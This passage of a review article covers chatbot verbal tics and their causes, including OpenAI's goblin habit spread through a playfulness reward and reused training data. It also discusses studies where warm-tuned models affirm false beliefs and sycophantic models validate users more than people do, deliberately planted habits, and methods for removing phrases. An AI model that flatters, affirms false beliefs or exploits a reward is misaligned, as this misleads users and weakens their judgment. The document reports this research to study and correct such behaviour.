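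In everyday use, the spread was less even. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional, according to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which takes its figures from OpenAI's chart. The habit may have spread mostly to styles that resembled the rewarded one. The instructions for Quirky and Friendly may also have invited odd metaphors.

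OpenAI also describes a loop that could pass the habit from one model to the next. A reward for playfulness favours some answers that happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as SFT examples, and the next round of training teaches the model to imitate them. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, although most mentions of frogs were justified.

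GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The loop would produce such an increase. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. If it did, the reward could have produced the increase directly.

In this case, the two explanations each seem to be right about a different stage. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5's SFT data would have concluded that the goblins came from training text, but that text was there because of an earlier reward. The lighthouse stories could have a similar history, since many of Olmo's training stories came from other models. In the goblin case, OpenAI had deliberately rewarded a playful style, and mentioning goblins was an easy way for the model to produce it, so the reward didn't depend on raters liking goblins.

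OpenAI's account gives relative increases but no absolute rates, so it is unclear how many answers contained a goblin even at the peak. It also doesn't explain why the model mentioned goblins in particular. Something other than the reward must have produced the first few mentions.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's "The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us" reports that the instruction came to light in a document OpenAI had posted on GitHub, and that it appeared twice in the same prompt.

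PC Gamer called this a "band aid" and doubted that OpenAI had dealt with the root cause. The label fits the instruction, which only told GPT-5.5 not to act on a tendency it still had. It is less fair to the repair as a whole, because removing the reward and filtering the data address the causes that OpenAI identified. The filter covers only the words that OpenAI thought to look for, so another metaphor could spread in the same way if developers keep rewarding playfulness and reusing the model's answers. OpenAI's account includes no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair.

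*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more serious criticism that people noticed this leak because it was a single odd noun, which anyone can search for. A reward could equally leak into how confident a model sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question, and a word search would not reveal that. The essay concludes that these hidden leaks are probably much more common than the ones people notice. This is plausible, but one case can't show how common they are. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, which may help with less obvious cases.

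### A retraining experiment that could settle the cause

All these cases are hard to interpret because several things changed between model versions, and nobody went back and changed only one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the public data behind Olmo 3's later training, and planted habits of their own in that data.

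In one case, researchers trained a model to bring up goblins. They rewrote the SFT answers to 5% of the prompts to include goblins, so that preference training would have something to build on. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they supplied new pairs in which only the chosen answer included goblins. Goblins then appeared in about half of the model's answers to a standard set of test questions. A habit can therefore become far more common in a model's output than in its training data, and spread well beyond the prompts that taught it.

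They also studied formatting habits that they had not planted. When they ran DPO on the unaltered data, the model used more bold type, em dashes, emoji, tables and horizontal lines. Since DPO was the only step between the two versions, it must have caused the increase. Removing the relevant tokens from the DPO data brought the rates back to roughly where they had been after SFT, and so did subtracting a penalty for the style from the reward. Removing the tokens gives better evidence of where the habits came from, because a strong enough penalty would suppress a habit whatever its origin.

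Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, used no em dashes in Freeburg's test. Both versions had the same base training, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards, although the two studies also used different prompts.

Neither of these experiments shows how much of a naturally occurring tic comes from SFT and how much from preference training. Peng and colleagues outline a test to isolate the effect of the preference data. Researchers would start every run from the same SFT model, keep the prompts and the amount of training fixed, and edit only the preference pairs that contain the construction. They would repeat the training with different random seeds so that chance variation in one run couldn't decide the result. A fuller version would also edit the SFT examples, which gives four kinds of run. The last two columns show how common the tic should be after training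 under each view.

| SFT examples | Preference pairs | If SFT text is the cause | If preferences are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Unedited | High | High |
| Unedited | Neutral | High | Low |
| Tic removed | Unedited | Low | High |
| Tic removed | Neutral | Low | Low |

"Neutral" means that the chosen and rejected answers contain the tic equally often. The two middle rows would show which stage is responsible, and if both contribute, both rows should give intermediate results. For the third row, the researchers would have to confirm that the model still used the tic occasionally after the edited SFT, or preference training would have nothing to amplify. The edits would also have to preserve length, or the experiment would have the same problem as the existing preference data.

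Juzek and colleagues suggest adding a bias in controlled amounts. Training models with 1%, 5% or 20% of the preference pairs favouring a phrase would show whether the habit grows in proportion or increases sharply after a certain point, as the formula for preference training suggests it can. To test the goblin loop, researchers could reward a phrase under one personality only, then train two successors, one with the first model's answers in its SFT data and one without. If the phrase spreads to other personalities before any answers are reused, the model is generalising. If it becomes more common only in the successor trained on those answers, the reused text is responsible.

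The name "Elara" would be a better tic to trace than the Mandarin contrast, which is rare in most of the open models. Olmo uses the name constantly, and Olmo's training data is public. At each stage, the researchers would need to record the share of answers with the tic, how often it recurs within an answer, and how many of the uses are unnecessary. From the total alone, they couldn't tell whether useful contrasts had disappeared along with the empty ones.

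These four runs would not test base training, which costs far more to repeat. To test it, researchers could train small models from scratch with and without a suspected source, such as Markdown text. A result from Olmo would not necessarily apply to ChatGPT or Claude, whose data and rewards are private. OpenAI and Anthropic could, however, run the same experiment on their own models.

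## Whether the habits do harm and what removing them changes

Some people consider verbal tics a matter of taste. The user with the drooping basil got sound advice, and the compliment and closing offer took only a few seconds to read. Others argue that an enthusiastic manner damages the content, because a model that has learned to please users will also excuse their mistakes. Two large studies published in 2026 are relevant to this dispute, though neither tested stock phrases directly.

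### Warm models and validating advice

In a *Nature* study that Wu and colleagues summarise, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o) to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They also affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks held up, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase in errors.

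An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for making answers warmer. The instructions call for reassurance, caring language and validation of the user's feelings, but they also require every fact to stay the same, forbid emoji and most greetings, and limit fillers such as "Oh". If the rewriting followed these instructions, training on accurate answers with few of the usual stock phrases made the models less accurate. They may have learned something more general from the examples, such as putting the user's feelings ahead of a correction.

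So a model's manner can affect its content, but the manner tested here was empathy rather than a verbal tic. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that increasing praise by intervening inside a running model left false agreement almost unchanged. The two results are compatible, because training on warm answers can change several behaviours at once. To test tics directly, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on plain answers and another on the same answers with "Great question!" at the start, then compare their errors.

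The other study, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Science*, is the source of Stanford's account of the user who pretended to be unemployed. According to Wu and colleagues, the researchers found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, the models would endorse about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

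The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's perspective. This may be why the replies changed people's minds, but the analysis was exploratory. The experiments also measured what participants said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they would do.

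The harm in these experiments seems to have come from what the replies endorsed and left out. Since the models rarely used the word "right", a filter that deleted "You're absolutely right!" would have left most of the advice unchanged. It might even have removed a cue that helps some readers discount flattery.

Stock phrasing may also do smaller harms. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Sourati and others in which rewriting by language models reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. No single writer would notice that loss, because it appears only when many texts are compared. Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models asked only to correct grammar shifted the writers' intended meaning.

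### Instructions

The easiest way to remove a habit is to tell the model to stop, as OpenAI did with Codex's mentions of goblins. Boggia tested this on corrective contrasts in Italian. Three sizes of Claude wrote speeches, promotional texts and argumentative essays, with and without a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid rejecting one idea to assert a grander one. The instruction reduced contrasts by 72% in speeches (from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words) and 70% in essays (from 56.9 to 17.2). Contrasts also fell by 48% in promotional texts, but that change could easily be due to chance.

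Boggia says that this brought the models back to roughly the human rate, which is about 14 contrasts per 10,000 words for speeches and 12 for essays. But only the average was close to that rate. The two larger models dropped to zero, and if the three wrote similar amounts, the smallest must still have used about 33 per 10,000 words in speeches.

Instructions seem to work better when they are specific. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, told 20 models to avoid clichéd names. Names became slightly more repetitive in 13 models, though the average change could be due to chance. A list of each model's 20 most frequent names had a much larger effect, described below.

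Boggia also generated six drafts and kept the one with the fewest contrasts, which reduced them by about two-thirds. Asking the model to rewrite its draft removed them all. Both methods require extra computation. Boggia did not measure whether any of these methods changed the content.

### Blocking phrases during sampling

A program can also block a phrase while the model is writing. The crude method is to forbid a token. But if "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", forbidding the first also blocks every other word that begins with that token. The sampler in *Antislop* waits until a complete banned phrase has appeared, goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is:

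p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

Here, s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. The penalty divides 0.99 by 100, which leaves 0.0099, still about 20 times the figure for "mural". The sampler discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so it discards "mural" and keeps "tapestry". If the model had several good alternatives, the same penalty would usually remove the word. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

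At full strength, the sampler removed all the targeted patterns, including "It's not X, it's Y", and an LLM judge rated the writing slightly higher than before. Forbidding tokens, by contrast, reduced the quality score from 68 to 28 out of 100 when the list had 8,000 patterns. The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation. Output speed fell by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long. Lists this long are a stress test, and shorter ones should slow it less. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which most users of commercial chatbots can't get.

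### Retraining against phrases

To avoid the delay, *Antislop* uses the sampler's corrections as training data. Each example is a text that stops just before a banned phrase, such as "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen ones are alternatives that the model itself considered plausible, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". The training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), minimises the sum of three terms:

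L = L_pref + λ₁L_target + λ₂L_rest

L_pref pushes the score of each chosen token above that of the rejected one. Its weight for each chosen token is (m − Δ) ÷ m, limited to between 0 and 1, where Δ is the chosen token's lead and m is the desired lead. If m is 2, the weight is 1 when the tokens have equal scores, one half when the lead is 1, and zero once the lead reaches 2, so L_pref stops pushing the scores apart. L_target discourages large changes to the scores of these tokens, and L_rest keeps the scores of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values.

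The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. DPO used the same pairs. MMLU tests general knowledge. Language models judged the two kinds of writing.

| Training | Patterns on list | Removed | Short writing | Long stories | MMLU | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 59.0% | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 55.9% | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 59.2% | 95 |
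| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 54.1% | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 57.1% | 74 |

FTPO removed at least as many patterns as DPO and did far less damage, especially to long stories. Targeting 2,000 patterns still lowered the model's scores by three points on MMLU and almost four on long stories. Llama 3.3 70B was prone to repetition and other faults after this kind of training, so the researchers changed only its final layer, and FTPO removed just 66% of the patterns.

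Without one of its safeguards, a rule that stops training once a chosen token is far enough ahead, FTPO removed 98% of the patterns, but the score for short writing fell from 68 to 20. The quality scores are less certain than they look, because Peng and colleagues found that LLM judges can prefer answers with unneeded contrasts. *Antislop* calls for repeating the ratings with human judges.

### An adapter with a dial

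Boggia used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights W alone and trains a small addition, BA. Someone running the model can detach the addition or scale it by a factor α:

W′ = W + αBA

With α at 0 the model is unchanged, and with α at 1 the adapter has its full effect. Boggia used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small enough to train on a single graphics processor. He first trained an adapter with DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but contrasts in new Italian texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers reduced contrasts from 75.4 to 1.7.

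In a further test, Boggia varied α. The figures are contrasts per 10,000 words.

| α | Speeches | Promotional texts | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

Essays matched the human rate of 12 when α was 0.75, but speeches had no contrasts at that setting. The rate of contrasts in promotional texts rose before it fell. Each figure comes from only two prompts with six texts each, so some of the unevenness may be noise. A user would still need a different setting for each genre to match human rates. Boggia read some outputs and found them coherent, but did not check systematically whether the adapter had changed their meaning or removed useful corrections.

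### What replaces a suppressed habit

A model that can't use its favourite expression has to write something else, and it may settle on a new favourite. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured this with 44,782 stories in four languages. Their measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the total number of named characters. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the others all have different names, SR is 12 ÷ 90, or 13%. The sum can be split into names that were already common in the model's ordinary stories and all other names. A name counts as common if at least 2% of the characters in those stories had it.

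Before any intervention, SR averaged 7.3%, nearly all of it from the old favourites. When the researchers told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names, the old favourites contributed only 0.2%, while other names contributed 1.4%, the most under any of the eight strategies. Gemma used "Hemlock" 44 times. A version of Gemma retrained with the *Antislop* method switched to "Fitzwilliam", which it used 51 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

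Lists of banned names cut the total from 7.3% to about 1.6% for the average model, so their conclusion that such lists don't remove the problem is too strong there. More seriously, the share of characters whose first names appear in official records of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German ones. The list made matters worse for Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters but used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times after receiving it.

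Their own method tracks newly overused names. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names and proposes five sets of names, with a probability for each. A program then picks the most probable set in which no name exceeds 2% of either the model's ordinary output or the current run. This reduced SR to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were still real, but it used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. The placeholders and multiple proposals produced most of the gain, reducing SR by 89% without tracking.

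Readers did not clearly prefer the results. Three people, including one of the researchers, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They found the new method's names more natural in six of the eight decided comparisons with ordinary stories, which could easily happen by chance. Readers may have had no clear preference because a name like Elara becomes tiresome only when it recurs over many stories.

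It is less clear whether phrases behave like names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict that banning "shimmer" would increase "glimmer", but they haven't tested it. In the Graphite counts that Franzen reports, Claude Opus 5.5 used almost no em dashes but nearly as many overused expressions as Opus 5, which is at least consistent with some displacement.

### Whether to eliminate a pattern or match the human rate

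A complete ban on a phrase is easy to check, and there is a reasonable argument for having chatbots use it less often than people do. People normally read many authors with different habits, but someone who uses one chatbot all day keeps reading the same author. A phrase that is unremarkable at its average rate across thousands of writers could still irritate that reader if the chatbot uses it at the same rate.

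Boggia argues for matching the human rate in each genre, because corrections can make an argument clearer and more honest. An emphatic contrast may suit a speech but not a hospital discharge summary. The Mandarin study supports the objection to a ban, since nearly half of the models' contrasts were useful. *Antislop* also warns that bans could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles, and recommends that people review the lists.

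But matching the human rate requires a reliable estimate of it, and Boggia's detector produces many more false positives in human text than in model text. If the rates from the Italian check described earlier also applied to the adapter test, and the detector missed equally few real contrasts in both kinds of text, the true human rate in essays would be about 2 rather than the measured 12, and the adapter's would be about 10 rather than 12.3. The setting meant to match the human rate would then produce about five times as many contrasts as people do.

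Even a perfectly measured rate does not show which uses to keep. If half of a model's contrasts are unneeded and training removes needed and unneeded ones in equal proportion, half of those that remain will still be unneeded. A better target is Wu and colleagues' measure, the share of responses with an unneeded use. It would let a model use many contrasts in an essay that needs them and none in a recipe.

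### What developers changed in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic presented clearer prose as an improvement in their September 2026 models. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* uses side-by-side answers to illustrate a reduction in stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail. They report that Anthropic's launch page for Claude Opus 5.5 responds to complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon, and says that answers now reach the main point earlier. A week later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) said that the new model "writes more clearly than our previous generation". Wu and colleagues treat such statements as goals and selected examples because none gives the rate of any tic across ordinary use.

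A plainer style can also make replies harder to read. According to The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026), a newsletter by a regular Claude user, Anthropic's release notes for that model promised a more direct tone and less "validation-forward phrasing". The user found the new replies harder to follow on complex work and wrote a standing instruction for Claude to define its terms and explain its reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a post by a GPT-6 Astra user who also complained that dense wording took more effort to read. These are individual impressions, but a model trained to be brief could plausibly drop explanations along with compliments.

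Anthropic also measures sycophancy, which the system card for Opus 5.5 defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. In about 4,000 automated investigations of each model, Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The difference is about 2% of the range, and Wu and colleagues report it without a test of statistical significance.

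An average of 1.60 could come from slight flattery in many conversations, or from one conversation in fifteen scoring 10 and the rest scoring 1. The definition combines praise with agreement, so the change in the average can't show whether Opus 5.5 gives fewer compliments, endorses fewer false claims, or both.

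## Why readers take fluent text for understanding

A chatbot's replies would still be grammatical, orderly and relevant to the question without the compliments and stock words. Those qualities probably persuade most readers that the system understands its subject.

When a person speaks fluently, listeners are usually right to infer understanding. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) points out that everyday remarks draw on what the speaker knows ("Not all birds can fly"), on reasoning ("You're 15, you can't go to a bar") and on goals ("Would you give me a ride, please?"). Listeners therefore treat speech as evidence of what is going on in the speaker's mind. Alan Turing relied on the same connection between speech and thought in 1950, when he proposed testing machine intelligence through conversation. In his test, a person questions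 a human and a machine and tries to work out which is the machine.

A clear explanation is stronger evidence of understanding when people who don't understand the subject can rarely give one. Suppose half the staff of a garden centre understand root rot. Nine in ten of those who understand it can explain it clearly, and so can one in ten of the rest, who have memorised a leaflet. A customer who hears a clear explanation can then be 90% sure that the speaker understands. If a machine would write an equally clear explanation with or without understanding, the customer would need other evidence to judge whether it understands.

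### Command of language and the ability to use it

Mahowald and colleagues divide linguistic ability into two kinds. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. They know that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", although the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb, and that "a days" is wrong while "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things, such as reasoning about a subject, making a request or flattering someone. It draws on memory, perception, social skill and knowledge of the world.

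A reply about a drooping basil plant shows formal competence if its sentences are well made, but functional competence only if the advice suits the plant. A well-written reply that recommended more water for a plant with waterlogged roots would show only formal competence. Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to believe that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. They also warn against the reverse mistake, which is to conclude that a system that reasons badly must be a poor model of language.

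The distinction between language and thought is based on the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or work out what a computer program does. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect.

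The aphasia cases show that people can think with very little language. They are weaker evidence that something could write well with very little thought, and a language model need not be organised like a brain. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats the separation inside models as something researchers have to test. GPT-2, an early model, provides more direct evidence, because it was much better at grammar than at making sense. When given "The meaning of life is" to continue, it wrote sentences in which every verb agreed with its subject and every clause was in a proper place, but it is hard to say what some of them mean.

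Mahowald and colleagues judged that models up to early 2024 had patchy functional competence. Models have improved so much since then that this verdict is out of date. The distinction between formal and functional competence is still useful, because well-made sentences are direct evidence only of formal competence.

### ELIZA

People drew the same inference from much simpler programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the first well-known chatbot between 1964 and 1966. In its most famous role, it imitated a psychotherapist. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looked for key words in what the user typed. A key word triggered a decomposition rule, which broke the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule then built the reply.

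Suppose a user types "I am worried about my basil". In a slightly simplified form, the program does the following:

1. It finds the key words "I am".
2. The decomposition rule separates them from whatever follows, which here is "worried about my basil".
3. A substitution changes "my" to "your".
4. The reassembly rule puts the result into a ready-made frame, "How long have you been …?"

The reply is "How long have you been worried about your basil?" It is grammatical and relevant, and sounds concerned. But the same rule would turn "I am the square root of nine" into a question about how long the user had been the square root of nine. When the program found no key word, it used a remark that suits almost any conversation, such as "Please go on".

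ELIZA's role as a therapist hid these limits. If a therapist asks a patient to say more about basil, the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of basil. ELIZA's users could supply a purpose for its questions themselves.

Many ELIZA users reportedly believed that the program understood them, even after someone had explained how it worked. Computer scientists now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to attribute human qualities to simple programs. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* refers to another reaction. But these reports are anecdotes, and wanting privacy is weak evidence that users thought the program understood them, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

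Language models can keep up the impression for much longer. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of Turing's test in which judges compared a model with a person. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56%. Careful instructions about what character to play helped the models. Judges in that test could not rely on conversation to pick out the human, let alone to find out how much the model understood.

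### Ease of reading

Processing fluency, the ease of taking in a text, can also affect how people judge it. Psychologists have tested this by making a statement easier or harder to read without changing its content.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, asked 229 students to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared in colours that were easy to read on a white background, such as blue and red, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow and light blue. The students rated the less readable statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the readable ones significantly more often.

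The effect was very small. The two groups' average ratings were about 0.13 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the ratings were normally distributed, a random rating from the readable group would be higher than one from the other group about 54% of the time.

In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to reproduce a later experiment on colour contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. After combining their results with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of easier reading on belief may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

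A related effect of wording also failed to replicate. Earlier research had found that people judged trivia more likely to be true when it was worded concretely rather than abstractly. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons ran two large replications, and Henderson reports that neither found an effect large enough to be of interest.

The evidence for repetition is much better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate statements as truer when they have seen them before. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the standardised difference was 0.37, nearly three times the one for colour. But repetition makes a claim familiar as well as easy to read. The studies also repeated the claim itself, whereas a chatbot's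 stock phrases usually introduce a new claim each time, so the results don't show whether a familiar phrase makes a new claim more believable.

The main evidence on judgements of intelligence is Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer tested whether this works. In one experiment, he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in graduate admissions essays with their longest synonyms. In another, he replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones.

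The table gives the average ratings. Essay scores run from −7 (certain to reject) to 7 (certain to accept), and the others are ratings of the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The p-values are recalculated from the published test statistics, using two-sided tests where applicable.

| What made the text harder to read | Students | Easier version | Harder version | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest synonyms in an essay | 70 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
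| A more complex translation of Descartes | 39 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.06 |
| Long words in a dissertation abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| An awkward font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
| A printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

In the first four experiments, students thought less of the author when the text was harder to read. The effect sizes were 0.44 in the dissertation experiment and 0.48 in the font experiment. Oppenheimer reports all four results as significant, though he used a one-sided test for the font. By the stricter standard, none of the four is convincing by itself, but the effects are all in the same direction. The font experiment is the most informative about the cause because the words were identical. Its instructions were in the same font as the text, so that students would not blame the author for choosing it.

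His explanation is that intelligence is hard to judge from a page of prose, so readers go by the effort of reading, which is easier to notice. But ease is only one influence. Half of the students who read the Descartes passage knew who had written it, and they rated the author about 1.7 points higher than those who thought the author was anonymous. The choice of translation made a difference of only 0.8 points. What readers already believe about a chatbot may likewise affect their judgment more than its style does.

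Oppenheimer's results also suggest that different habits of chatbot prose have opposite effects. Clear sentences in a sensible order make a reply easy to read, which should make the writer seem more intelligent. Using "tapestry" and "intricate" where plainer words would do should make the writer seem less intelligent. But Oppenheimer's readers were all Stanford students, and the authors they judged were all human. Readers with less education may be more impressed by long words.

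### Long explanations and confident openings

Experiments with chatbots have measured trust more directly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice, on subjects such as science and law, or short trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

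The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which for a multiple-choice question was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer relative to the other options. In their illustration, the model assigns answer C a probability of 0.46, but someone who reads its explanation is 95% sure that C is right. The explanation sounds as definite as it would if the probability were close to 1.

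People generally overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. So the probabilities contained some information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had already chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the extra sentences could not have made the answer more accurate. People usually need some knowledge to write a long, coherent explanation, but a language model can lengthen any answer on request.

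The size of the overestimate depends partly on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The same trust would be better justified on easier questions, or with a newer model that makes fewer mistakes.

Retrieved passages, like a model's fluent explanations, can make people too confident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged claims unaided, with retrieved passages, with a model's explanation, or with both. Participants who had help reported an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgements were wrong. Those who read only the model's explanations were less confident than those who read the retrieved passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong. People may therefore trust chatbot answers partly because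 they trust any text that appears to supply evidence.

In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked seven endocrinologists to score four AI models' answers to questions about type 2 diabetes. The models explained facts and gave advice on daily life well, but they were weaker on reasoning about medication. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the authority that polished wording can lend to weak clinical content. They did not compare polished and plain versions of the same answer, so their study describes the illusion but does not measure it. They also interviewed 21 patients, who did not simply trust the AI. One said that if the AI and the doctor disagreed, "I will always follow the doctor."

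Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Fluency Fallacy" for a failure to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when fluent text accompanies both. Their subject is simulated societies in which a language model controls each character and also writes the character's reasons. They propose to measure the failure as:

FF = 1 − AUC

Here AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid decision gets a higher plausibility rating than a randomly chosen invalid one. Suppose an evaluator gives two valid decisions 0.9 and 0.6, and two invalid ones 0.8 and 0.5. The valid decision has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75 and FF is 0.25. At an FF of 0.5, the evaluator does no better than chance.

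They report no measurements, and a high FF would not by itself prove that fluency was the cause, since the decisions might be hard to judge. But they recommend that evaluators look at records of what the characters did, such as payments and votes, without the written reasons. If evaluators did much better with the records alone, that would be good evidence that the prose had misled them.

### What "Great question!" implies

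Stock phrases may add to the impression of understanding because many of them imply a mental act. "Great question!" implies that the speaker judged the question better than most. "You're absolutely right!" implies that the speaker checked the claim, and "honest caveat" implies a decision to be frank. A corrective contrast implies that the speaker considered one idea and rejected it for a better one. When a person uses these phrases sincerely, they have usually done something like what the phrase implies. A chatbot that opens every reply with "Great question!" does so even after a careless question, so the phrase is not evidence that it judged the question at all.

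No published experiment appears to have tested whether such phrases make readers credit a chatbot with more understanding. The closest evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who also varied how the explanations began. Openings such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answer, so readers evidently took them as a report on what the model knew. When the researchers matched the openings to the model's actual confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting wrong answers.

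Unlike an expression of doubt, "Great question!" is about the person asking, not the answer. To test the compliment's effect, researchers could show people the same answers with the compliment, with a neutral sentence of the same length, or with neither. The neutral sentence is needed because length alone can raise confidence. Half of the answers should be wrong, and participants should rate how likely each answer is to be correct and how well the system understood the question. The compliment might raise ratings of understanding without changing ratings of correctness.

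### When smoothness counts against the speaker

Smoother speech does not always seem more competent. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people in Ireland played an online game with a computer voice. The player and the voice took turns naming an object on a grid for the other to pick out. Some objects were visible to only one of them. The voice spoke fluently to 30 of the 56 participants in the analysis and began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for the other 26.

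Before the game, the two groups rated the voice about equally for competence and dependability. Afterwards, ratings of the fluent voice had fallen, while those of the hesitant voice had hardly changed. The researchers had expected hesitation to make the voice seem less competent. They suggest that hesitation suited a game in which neither side could see everything.

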